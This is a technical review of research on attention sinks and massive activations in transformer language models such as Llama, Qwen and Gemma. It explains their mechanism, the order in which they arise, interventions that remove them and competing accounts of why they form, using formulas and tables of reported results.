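RMSNorm has given $x$ the length $\sqrt{d}$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$, then $s^{\top}x = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and

$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

(The preprint has $\lambda_k\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ in the last line, which loses the square.) Here is what the formula gives for a model with 4,096 entries in its hidden state:

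| Cosine between $x$ and $s$ | Output as a multiple of $\lambda_k$ |
| --- | --- |
| 0.016 (typical of a random direction) | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 256 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 |

Raising the cosine from 0.05 to 0.5 thus makes the output 100 times larger, whereas a linear block would make it only 10 times larger. The actual ratio is somewhat larger because SiLU reduces the output when the alignment is weak. SiLU also keeps the gate near zero for inputs that point away from $s$, whose outputs would otherwise be just as large because the cosine is squared.

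The formula also helps explain why the massive activations appear together. Sun and colleagues found that all the entries with massive activations share almost the same eigenvector, and that the neurons with unusually large output weights have nearly parallel vectors $g_n$ and $u_n$. Suppose that one such neuron dominates the sum. Then $s$ is the common direction of its two vectors, and

$$\lambda_k \approx D_{k,n}\,\lVert g_n\rVert\,\lVert u_n\rVert$$

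Only the output weight $D_{k,n}$ differs between entries, so an input that aligns with $s$ activates all of them at once, and the ratio between their values is the same for every input.

The four massive activations in Llama-2-7B match this prediction. They occur in two entries on two tokens, presumably with the two largest on one token and the two smallest on the other. The ratio within the first pair is 1.69 (2622 / 1547) and within the second is 1.68 (802 / 477.3), although the values in the first pair are more than three times those in the second.

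### Massive activations without the gated block

This derivation describes how trained Llama and Qwen models produce massive activations, but other designs can too. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying only the feed-forward block.

| Feed-forward block | Largest activation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated, as in Llama | 3,818 | 10.1 |
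| Two layers with a GeLU function between them | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| One linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
| None (extra attention blocks instead) | 637 | 10.8 |

The second design does not multiply two projections of the input together, and GeLU is almost linear for large positive values. The design still produces activations nearly as large as the gated block's, so quadratic growth is effective but not required for reaching such values. The last two models build their massive activations gradually over several layers and reach less than a fifth of the size.

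The size of the activation also depends on weight decay, a standard setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training. The largest activation was 3,818 in the first model, which used a weight decay of 0.1, and rose to 12,275 without weight decay. This increase is plausible for an amplifier whose strength is a product of three weights, though Sun and colleagues did not trace it to particular neurons.

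### Rise, plateau and fall

In the pretrained models, one or two early feed-forward blocks write the massive activations, and one or more late blocks remove them. Sun and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks together from 1, so their block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 1. Converted to layers, their results are as follows (the early layer for Llama-3-8B comes from Oh and colleagues):

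| Model | Number of layers | Layers that write them | Layers that remove them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 1 | 30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 3 | 38, 39 (attention) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3, 4 | 26, 27 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 | 44, 45, 46, 47 (attention) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6 | 34, 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6 | 39 (attention) |

All the blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks except the four marked as attention. So attention blocks help remove massive activations in some of these models, but they don't write them in any of these models.

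Between the two stages, the massive activations stay in the residual stream until another block cancels them. Sun and colleagues found that the blocks in between usually add values to these entries that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations themselves. For an activation of 2,500, that is a change of 2.5 to 25 per block.

The late blocks remove the massive activations by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, only the blocks at the two ends of the plateau have exceptionally large matrices $U_k$, so the removal seems to use the same kind of amplifier as the rise. A nearly fixed correction is enough because the massive activations hardly vary from text to text. Removing them presumably helps because the model normalises the hidden state once more before it predicts the next token. If the massive activations remained, they would dominate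 the normalised state, and the prediction after the first token would be almost the same whatever that token was.

### What brings the first token into line?

The amplifier explains how a modest alignment with $s$ becomes a massive activation. It doesn't explain why the first token aligns with $s$ in the first place. Sun and colleagues point out that at position 1, the whole attention block reduces to one fixed linear map:

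$$y_1 = x_1 W_{VO}, \qquad W_{VO} = \sum_{h} W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

They argue that this map steers first tokens towards $s$. The alignment is well supported, since nearly every token in the vocabulary develops massive activations when it is in the first position. But the map alone can't explain the difference between first and later tokens.

Suppose the map in layer 0 gave nearly every token a large enough component along $s$ to develop a massive activation. If all heads attended in the same way, a later token's output would be an average of these results, so its component along $s$ would also be large enough, and later tokens would develop massive activations too. Averaging preserves the direction that tokens share and removes each token's deviation from it. These deviations differ from token to token, and they can't all point towards $s$.

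So something must convert many different deviations into the same signal. Yona and colleagues' analysis of Llama-2-7B offers two candidates. One is that each attention head handles a different group of tokens, and a token's own value may have a large component along $s$ specifically in the head that puts little attention on it when other tokens are available. The other is the nonlinear feed-forward block of layer 0, whose neuron 912 could pass on the distinction between first and later tokens in a form that no longer depends on which token it is. No one has traced either possibility through to neuron 7890 in layer 1.

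In Qwen3-8B, the early difference must persist through more layers. The unsigned note on this model reports that isolating a token in layers 0 and 1 is enough to make it a sink, but the massive activation appears only in the feed-forward block of layer 6. Before then, the token passes through five more attention blocks, each of which can mix in other tokens' values. The note also reports a search for a single entry of the hidden state that marks the token as isolated and causes the massive activation. The search found none, but the mark could still be a direction spread over many entries, which such a search would miss.

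In Mistral-7B, alignment can also depend on the surrounding tokens. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a text without a BOS token has massive activations at the first full stop and not at the first token. This supports the suspicion that Mistral's sink moves elsewhere when BOS is missing. When a BOS token is placed in front of the text, it has the massive activations and the full stop does not. If the BOS token comes after the full stop, both have them. The full stop's starting vector is the same in all three cases, so whether it aligns with the amplified direction must depend on what it can attend to.

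One could find the heads responsible by running the same token at position 1 and at a later position, and measuring how much each early-layer head moves it towards $s$.

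## How does a massive activation draw attention, and can either exist without the other?

In Llama-2-7B, attention shifts to the first token one layer after the massive activation appears. The activation can't draw attention through its size alone, because RMSNorm preserves only the direction of a hidden state.

### From a massive activation to a fixed key

Take two tokens with hidden states of 4,096 entries. Both have the value 1,000 in the same entry, and each of their other entries is 1 or −1 at random. In the dot product of the two vectors, the random entries roughly cancel, so the cosine similarity is about

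$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + 4095} \approx 0.996$$

Without the shared entry it would be about 0. RMSNorm (leaving out its learned scale factors) turns the 1,000 into 63.9 and every 1 into 0.064. The differences between the two tokens remain, but they are now too small to have much effect.

The same formula shows how large the shared entry has to be:

| Shared entry | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- |
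| 0 | about 0 |
| 64 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 |
| 12,000 | 0.99997 |

Increasing the activation beyond 1,000 has almost no further effect. In 2026, Sun and colleagues used this saturation to explain why larger massive activations don't produce stronger sinks. Training without weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, but the sink score fell from 0.46 to 0.34. They also confirmed the change of direction in Llama-2-7B, where the vectors of tokens about to develop massive activations point in various directions before the feed-forward block of layer 1 and in nearly the same direction after it.

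Li and colleagues measured the first token's normalised hidden state in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B. Entry 2533 had a magnitude of 1.26, about 263 times the average of 0.0048. If we ignore the small entries, the key is just one row of the key matrix, multiplied by a constant:

$$k_1 \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,\gamma_c\,(W_K)_{c}$$

Here $c$ is the index of the dominant entry, $\gamma_c$ is its learned scale factor, and $(W_K)_c$ is the matching row of $W_K$. Llama-2-7B has a second massive entry, which adds another row, but the ratio between the two entries hardly varies, so the sum is still nearly constant. RoPE then rotates the key by the same angles in every text, because the first token is always at position 1. The key therefore barely depends on what the first token is.

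### Why a short key can win

A constant key is not necessarily a long one. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state is far longer than those of other tokens, while its keys and values are much shorter. To see how a short key can still draw attention, we can split the attention score into lengths and an angle:

$$q_i k_1^{\top} = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_1\rVert\cos(q_i, k_1)$$

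Gu and colleagues found that the product of the lengths is comparatively small for the first token and the cosine is much larger than for other tokens. Here is an invented example, for a head of width 128 and a query of length 20:

| | First token | Each of 63 other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of key | 8 | 15 |
| Cosine with query | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score, divided by √128 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Attention weight | 84% | 0.25% |

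The first token's key is about half as long as the others, but its better alignment gives it most of the attention.

In Llama-2-7B, the learned scale factors may keep the key short. Without them, entry 2533 should have a value of at least 32 after RMSNorm, given the usual sizes of the two massive activations. The measured value is 1.26, so the entry's scale factor must be below 0.04. The model thus writes a very large number into the residual stream and then shrinks it before the attention block reads it, keeping mainly the vector's direction.

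The massive activation only provides a fixed target, and each head still has to learn queries that point towards it. Sun and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of two heads, one with a sink and one without. In the head with a sink, the queries lay closer to the first token's key than to the other keys, while in the other head they were about equally far from the first token's key and the rest.

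Li and colleagues looked for the same alignment in the weights of layer 2. For each head, they found the direction along which the query matrix produces its largest outputs and compared it with the first token's key. In heads where the two aligned closely, nearly every token's query had a positive score with that key. This shows a consistent preference for the first token but doesn't measure the strength of the sink, because a positive score can be small.

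The target's key also has to differ from the other keys. In a sequence of one repeated token, every position can have the same massive activations, and in that case no sink forms.

### Which comes first within a forward pass?

This mechanism suggests that the massive activation causes the sink. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because some experiments examine which comes first as a trained model processes text, layer by layer, while others examine which appears first during training. A trained model's sink could depend on massive activations even if the sink appeared first during training.

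In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Hengyu Li (2026; not one of the researchers behind the variance account) compared the layer in the forward pass where the BOS token's largest activation jumps most with the layer where attention to that token jumps most. The massive activation came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia-410m, and in the same layer in Llama-3-8B. The tie in Llama-3-8B may only reflect how layers are counted, since an activation that layer 1 writes is also part of the input to layer 2.

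In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations cause attention sinks. In Qwen3-4B, they traced the massive activation to the feed-forward block of a single layer, layer 7 by their count, where the first token's activations become several hundred times larger. A strong sink follows in layer 8.

But Shi and colleagues' attention maps already show a sink in layer 7. Attention runs before the feed-forward block in each layer, so the massive activation that layer 7's feed-forward block writes can't be the cause. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the early sink to a rigid direction that the first token's hidden state already has. If they are right, a token can draw attention before it has a massive activation, as long as its direction is already distinctive.

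The BOS token that Kiya and colleagues moved to position 16 is a clearer exception. In Mistral-7B, its massive activations appear in layer 1, after the sink, so the sink must start in layer 0. In Llama-3.2-3B, both appear in layer 0, where the attention block runs first. Only Llama-2-7B shows the expected order, with massive activations in layer 1 and the sink in layer 2.

An early sink at a BOS token is consistent with the mechanism. In layer 0, a token's hidden state is its starting vector, which for the BOS token is the same in every text. Its key is therefore constant even without a massive activation, and heads can learn to match it. An ordinary first token's key varies, because its starting vector depends on which token it is. The early sink doesn't show that heads in later layers could form a sink without the massive activation.

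### Removing massive activations from a trained model

Hengyu Li tested this dependence by taking the three entries that had massive activations and, after every layer, setting them to either zero or their median for that layer. He used eight sequences of 128 tokens, each starting with BOS.

| Model | Attention to BOS, unchanged | Attention to BOS, entries overwritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
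| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |

In Llama-3-8B the sink disappears. Overwriting three random entries instead had almost no effect, so the massive entries are clearly special.

Li calls the effect on Llama-3-8B surgical because the average attention that tokens gave to themselves and to their immediate predecessors hardly changed, ending at 0.044 and 0.040. This is less reassuring given that even attention over 128 tokens would produce similar averages, with 0.042 going to the token itself, 0.035 to its predecessor and 0.042 to the BOS token. The average entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention, rose from 1.37 to 3.84, close to the 3.88 that perfectly even attention would give.

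If these averages cover all positions equally, the intervention flattened nearly all of the model's attention, not just the sink. The model's loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, above the 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The experiment shows that the sink in Llama-3-8B depends on these entries, but so does almost everything else in the model.

GPT-2 and Pythia also lost much of their ability to predict text, but they kept their sinks. Li attributes the difference to architecture. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a hidden state before rescaling it, while Llama uses RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. The three models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that normalization is the cause.

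The GPT-2 result also seems to conflict with that of Ran-Milo and colleagues, who removed about a third of the attention to position 1 by zeroing the key weights for the same three entries. But removing large values from the residual stream, unlike zeroing key weights, makes LayerNorm enlarge everything that remains, which could strengthen other routes to the sink.

Shi and colleagues tried a gentler intervention called WeMask. In each attention block after the layer where the massive activation appears, they set to zero the entries of the first token's input that have the largest learned scale factors in RMSNorm. They applied it to fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B without further training. The table shows average accuracy on five general benchmarks after instruction tuning, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems after separate fine-tuning on mathematics.

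| Share of entries masked | General benchmarks | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.43% | 20.26% |
| 10% | 64.91% | 21.96% |
| 30% | 64.88% | 22.01% |
| 50% | 64.74% | 21.38% |
| 70% | 64.63% | 22.08% |
| 100% | 37.89% | 20.89% |

Partial masking gives small gains and weakens the sink seen in attention maps. Shi and colleagues conclude that a moderate sink is better than a dominant one or none. Masking everything ruins performance on the general benchmarks but not on GSM8K, so their claim that removing the sink consistently degrades performance is too strong.

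WeMask is indirect evidence that the massive activation causes the sink. It selects entries by scale factor, and in Llama-2-7B a massive entry appears to have a tiny scale factor. When Shi and colleagues instead masked the entries with the largest activations, performance dropped substantially. The two masks clearly don't select the same entries, and WeMask may leave the massive activation in place. It does show that changing the direction of the first token's normalised state can weaken the sink.

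### Training models with only one of the two

A trained model may depend on massive activations only because its weights developed around them. To test whether sinks need them in general, Sun and colleagues also varied the normalisation in the models they trained from scratch.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink score | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: RMSNorm before each block | 10.1 | 0.46 | 3,818 |
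| RMSNorm before and after each block | 9.8 | 0.45 | 520 |
| RMSNorm after each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 0.42 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 0.61 | 153 |

The extra RMSNorm limits how much a block can add to the residual stream, which makes very large activations harder to build. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately into a fixed range. Because it doesn't divide by the magnitude of the whole vector, one large entry can't shrink the others.

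All three alternatives keep strong sinks, but they don't test the mechanism equally well. An activation of 520 can still dominate the direction of a hidden state, with a cosine similarity of about 0.985 in the example above, so the second row shows only that a sink doesn't need activations in the thousands. An activation of 92 would give a cosine similarity of only 0.67 if the other entries had a size of 1. The DynamicTanh model is the best counterexample, because it lacks the step that turns a massive activation into a fixed direction. Sun and colleagues report that it still uses the first token as its sink, through another strategy they don't identify.

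Sink scores and massive activations don't rise together in other models either. The models without gated feed-forward blocks all had higher sink scores than the standard one. The attention-only model had the highest score, 0.74, but the smallest massive activations of the four. But normalising a block's output does not guarantee a sink, since Gemma-2 does this and has no sinks.

Sun and colleagues obtained the reverse case in runs that left the early positions out of the training loss, which normally covers every position in a sequence. The model was therefore trained only on predictions with a long context.

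| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Sink score | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 0.46 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 0.08 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 0.01 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 0.06 | 30,634 |

The sinks nearly vanish while the massive activations grow up to eleven times larger. A constant key is evidently available in these models, but few heads use it. However, Sun and colleagues measured sinks on texts sampled from the web. If those texts were short, they tested the models at positions that the training loss had ignored. Sinks may behave differently in longer texts.

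Head width affects both attention sinks and massive activations. When Sun and colleagues widened each head from 8 to 128 dimensions, the sink score rose from 0.04 to 0.46 and the largest activation from 291 to 3,818. They argue that a wider head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others. Widening the heads also increased total attention capacity, but with capacity fixed, going from 512 heads of width 8 to 16 heads of width 256 still raised the sink score from 0.11 to 0.52.

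These experiments show that attention sinks and massive activations can each exist without the other in at least some designs. They don't contradict the result for Llama-3-8B, because a model trained with standard normalisation can come to rely on massive activations even if a different design would have made them unnecessary. The experiments compare models at the end of training, so they can't show which of the two appeared first.

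### Which comes first in training?

Measurements during training have not settled whether massive activations or attention sinks come first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) followed Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters through 143,000 training steps. The BOS token's large hidden state and the sink both appeared around step 1,000 and stayed synchronised, which would fit either order. The paper presents massive activations as the driver, but its proof is about another effect, the compression of a text's hidden states into a few directions. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

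Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the sink drives the massive activation. Their argument starts from the gradients that training uses to adjust a model. A gradient measures how the loss would change if a given vector changed slightly. Write $g_t$ for the gradient that reaches a head's output at position $t$. The gradient for the first token's value vector is then

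$$\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{t,1}\, g_t$$

Every later token that attends to the first token sends part of its gradient back to it. Suppose that each of 63 later tokens gives the first token 80% of its attention. The attention weights on the first token, including its weight of 1 on itself, then add up to 51.4, compared with an average of 0.2 for each other token. Any part of the gradient that the positions share is therefore about 250 times larger at the first token. Chen and Yao call such a token a gradient sink.

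This concentration appeared in models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. The gradients of the keys, and especially of the values, were much larger at the first token than at other positions. The gradient of the first query was exactly zero because that query has no effect on the attention weights.

Massive activations can counteract this concentration because of how RMSNorm passes gradients backwards. It multiplies them by a factor no larger than

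$$\frac{\max_k |\gamma_k|}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the root-mean-square size of the hidden state. Making the hidden state 100 times longer lowers this limit by a factor of 100. In the trained models, the reduction was indeed almost inversely proportional to the length of the hidden state. Chen and Yao therefore interpret massive activations as a way for training to keep the first token's gradients under control.

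To test this, they trained new models with a change called V-scale, which shrinks short value vectors:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

The constant $C$ is learned separately for each head. A value vector with $\lVert v\rVert^2 = 9C$ keeps 90% of its length, while one with $\lVert v\rVert^2 = C/9$ keeps 10%. For the shorter vector, the gradient also shrinks to 10% in every direction perpendicular to the vector and to 28% along it. V-scale leaves the calculation of attention weights unchanged. It mainly reduces the gradients at the first token, which usually has a short value vector.

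The V-scale models had sinks about as strong as those of ordinary models, but the hidden states of their first tokens had clearly smaller norms. This supports the prediction that reducing the gradient concentration weakens massive activations, though it doesn't eliminate them.

But V-scale doesn't isolate the gradients, because it also changes the forward pass. An ordinary model might develop massive activations partly because they give the first token a short value vector, so that attending to it adds little to a head's output. V-scale makes short values even shorter, which would reduce the need for massive activations even if gradients played no part. A cleaner test would scale the gradient without changing the value.

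*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) raises another objection. The gradient argument gives a minimum size for the activation but no penalty for exceeding it, so it doesn't predict that massive activations will peak during training and then decline.

When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the sink score rose from 0.46 to 0.63 while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. This adds to the problem, because a stronger sink should not normally come with a smaller activation if massive activations mainly offset the gradients that sinks attract. The models trained only on long contexts are even harder to explain, since they have the weakest sinks but some of the largest activations. Chen and Yao describe their work as explaining why massive activations are useful once gradients concentrate, not as a complete account of how training produces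 either phenomenon.

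## Why do trained models keep the sink, and what happens when its cause is removed?

The causal mask sets the first token apart even before training, but a sink forms only if training rewards heads for attending to that token. Most explanations of that reward start from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head must attend to some token even when it has nothing useful to add.

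### How a head can do nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed that many heads learn a "no-op", leaving a token's residual stream unchanged or nearly so. Softmax doesn't allow weights of zero, but a head can get almost the same result by putting its weight on a token with a very short value vector.

This takes large differences between attention scores. Suppose that a head gives the share $p$ of its weight to one of $n$ tokens and splits the rest evenly. That token's score must exceed the others by

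$$\ln\frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

With 64 tokens, a 99% share of the attention requires a score lead of 8.7, 99.9% requires 11.0 and 99.99% requires 13.4. No finite lead gives exactly 100%. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that training therefore keeps pushing the scores further apart, and that this creates outliers elsewhere in the network. They proposed either clipping the softmax outputs or adding a gate on the attention output. Both methods made the outliers much smaller, and so the models easier to quantise, without hurting performance.

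Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the BOS token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. The head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

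The no-op account also applies to models without a causal mask. Bondarenko and colleagues tested their remedies on BERT and vision transformers as well as on OPT, a causal language model. Because the account is this general, it helps explain sinks at BERT's separator token but doesn't predict which token becomes the sink. Li and colleagues call their variance account complementary because it uses the causal mask to explain why the sink forms at position 1, while the no-op account explains what the sink is for.

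### The first key as a bias

If the sink only has to absorb attention, the model shouldn't need a real token for it. Gu and colleagues tested this in their small Llama-style models by giving each head one extra learned key, $k^*$, with a value fixed at zero. The weights on the real tokens become

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i k_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d'})}{\exp(q_i k^{*\top}/\sqrt{d'}) + \sum_{m=1}^{i}\exp(q_i k_m^{\top}/\sqrt{d'})}$$

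and no longer have to sum to one. They compared this with several other additions, measuring how often the addition and the first real token acted as sinks.

| Addition | Sink score of the addition | Sink score of the first token | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.18 | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 0.74 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in each head | 0.73 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
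| Learned key with a value of zero | 0.73 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 0.18 | 3.73 |

Every addition that includes a key removes the sink from the first token and hardly changes the loss. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token normally acts as a key bias, which absorbs surplus attention and need not contribute any content.

The extra keys also removed the massive activations. In the zero-value design, the first token could attend only to itself and to an extra key whose value was zero, so its attention output still pointed in the direction of its own value vector. An unmixed direction evidently doesn't lead to massive activations or a sink if there is an easier way to get the same benefit during training.

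The benefit depends on the extra value being small. When Gu and colleagues fixed the extra value at a vector of length 1, the extra key's sink score was still 0.70. At length 5 it fell to 0.44, and at length 20 to 0.02, while the first token's score rose to 0.26 and massive activations returned. This also supports the no-op account, because attending to a long value vector changes the residual stream.

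OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a similar mechanism built in. Each head $h$ has a learned number $s_h$, and its softmax denominator includes an extra term, $\exp(s_h)$. This term acts like an extra key whose value is zero and whose score is the same for every query. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that such a term can take over the first token's role, though they don't show how completely it does so in models as large as gpt-oss.

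### Limiting over-mixing

Each attention layer blends information across tokens, and after enough layers the tokens' hidden states can become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this over-mixing, so the whole model benefits when many heads do nothing.

"Mixing" has two senses in this literature. Over-mixing describes how tokens blend throughout the model, whereas value non-mixing describes a single token's attention output. The two ideas are compatible because an unmixed first token can become the sink, and the sink can then reduce blending among the other tokens.

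To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $n$ after $L$ layers. They derive the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_n^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}}\,\bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

A path is a chain of positions through which the change can travel, one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention weights of all heads for one step, plus a term for staying at the same position through the residual stream. The constant $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify the change. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although the change would alter them too.

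Sinks reduce the weights along these paths. With even attention, the 64th token gives every token about 1.6% of its weight. If it gives 90% to the first token instead, each of the others gets about 0.16%. A change that passes between tokens twice is then about 100 times weaker. The weight on the first token doesn't carry changes from later tokens, because they can't affect its hidden state. A sink in the middle of the text would only partly share this advantage, because the tokens before it can affect its hidden state.

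Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the BOS token. The account predicts this, but removing the token may also disrupt the model in other ways, as it did in the small models they trained with a fixed BOS token.

The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. Barbero and colleagues measured the Llama 3.1 family on 170 prompts, using a strict threshold of 0.8:

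| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a sink at BOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

In the largest model, nearly 80% of heads give the BOS token more than 80% of their attention on average. The trend is in the expected direction, but these models differ in width and number of heads as well as depth, and a larger model may have more specialised heads that are idle on most texts.

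Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, changing only the length of the training sequences. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks. Sinks became more common as the sequences got longer, then levelled off, while the models' losses stayed similar.

Long contexts don't always have this effect. In 2026, Sun and colleagues left early positions out of the training loss, and the sinks nearly vanished. If over-mixing were the main reason for sinks, models trained only on long contexts should have needed them most. Early positions may matter because a head there often has nothing relevant to attend to, though the result may also depend on the length of the test texts.

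### What massive activations add

Over-mixing may also help explain why massive activations accompany sinks. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that the sink reduces mixing among ordinary tokens by drawing their attention away from each other, while the massive activation reduces mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens.

If every token attends heavily to the first one, a long value vector there would add the same content to all of them and make them more alike. A short value vector would avoid this, and in models with massive activations the first token's value vector is usually short. The paper reports that removing the sink token's value vector restores the sink even when massive activations are absent. So a massive activation seems to be only one way of making attention to the sink harmless.

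Gu and colleagues' results with extra keys fit this well. When the extra key's value vector was fixed at zero, the model had a sink but no massive activations, and massive activations came back as the fixed vector got longer. Chen and Yao's V-scale, which shrinks short value vectors, also weakened massive activations but kept the sink.

### A task that requires a sink

These accounts explain why a sink is useful, but they don't show that a model needs one. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that softmax transformers can't solve one simple task without a sink.

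Each input starts with a BOS token that has no content. Every later token contains random numbers. One of these tokens is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. The task imitates heads like Gemma's apostrophe head, which act on a signal and otherwise do nothing.

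The theorem concerns a single attention head with no other blocks. As the head's largest error approaches zero, its attention weight on the BOS token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger, except on a share of inputs that shrinks to zero. The argument is easiest to follow for short inputs. Here, $w(x)$ is a token's value vector after the output projection.

At position 1, the head can attend only to the BOS token, so its output is $w(\mathrm{BOS})$. The correct output is zero, so $w(\mathrm{BOS})$ must be close to zero. If position 2 holds an ordinary token $x_2$, the output there is

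$$\alpha_{2,1}\,w(\mathrm{BOS}) + \alpha_{2,2}\,w(x_2) \approx \alpha_{2,2}\,w(x_2)$$

The product $\alpha_{2,2}\,w(x_2)$ must also be close to zero, so either the weight $\alpha_{2,2}$ or the value $w(x_2)$ has to be tiny. But if the values of many ordinary tokens were tiny, the head couldn't output their average when a trigger came next. Two inputs with different ordinary tokens would produce nearly the same output, except for differences along the direction of the trigger's value. So the weight must be tiny, which leaves almost all of the attention on BOS.

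This proof uses the causal mask, which forces the BOS token to attend only to itself and so makes its value vector zero. But the task always provides a BOS token without content, so it doesn't explain why an ordinary first token becomes a sink.

Ran-Milo also proves that a head with ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly with no weight on BOS. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so the head can output zero by giving every token a weight of zero. In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax models had strong sinks and trained ReLU models had none.

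The theorem is much weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that at least one layer has a near-total sink at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink. The proof therefore shows that softmax can make a sink unavoidable, but it can't explain why most heads in a large language model have sinks. The theorem also omits the feed-forward blocks of a language model, which could cancel an unwanted output.

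### Training without an isolated first token

Gu and colleagues also trained a small model that treated the first five tokens of each sequence as a prefix. In this design, prefix tokens can normally all attend to each other, while later tokens follow the usual causal mask, so no token has to attend only to itself. One token still became a sink and had massive activations, but it could be any of the five rather than always the first.

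This comes close to a direct test of the causal mask, which comparisons with diffusion models can't provide. It suggests that training creates a sink even without self-concentration, and that self-concentration helps determine where it forms. Prefix tokens still differed from later tokens in that every later token could attend to them and the model never had to predict them.

Another variation let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens. Once the first token had left the window, the earliest visible token typically did not become a sink. It was the farthest token available, but it had itself attended to earlier tokens, so the result favours self-concentration over distance as the explanation. Small windows prevented sinks from forming at all, much as short contexts did in Barbero and colleagues' models.

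### Attention weights that don't sum to one

Sigmoid attention removes the sum-to-one rule by turning each score into a weight between 0 and 1 on its own. If a head needs a sink because it can't give every token a weight near zero, this change should remove the sink. Gu and colleagues compared it with softmax and with a version of sigmoid attention that divides the weights by their sum. (For the version without normalisation, they rescaled the weights only to calculate the sink score.)

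| Attention | Non-embedding parameters | Sink score | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 60 million | 0.18 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 60 million | 0.004 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, normalised | 60 million | 0.30 | 3.74 |

The sink disappears when attention weights are not normalised and returns when they are, so normalisation itself matters, not just the exponential function in softmax. In two models with 1 billion parameters each, the sink score was 0.45 with softmax attention and 0.02 with sigmoid attention. Sigmoid attention also prevented massive activations.

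These results support the no-op and key-bias accounts. They are also compatible with the over-mixing account, since a head can reduce blending by making all its weights small. Li and colleagues interpret them as support for the variance account, because outputs that are not averages don't lose variance with position. Normalisation brings back both the averaging and the need for a no-op, so we can't use the experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

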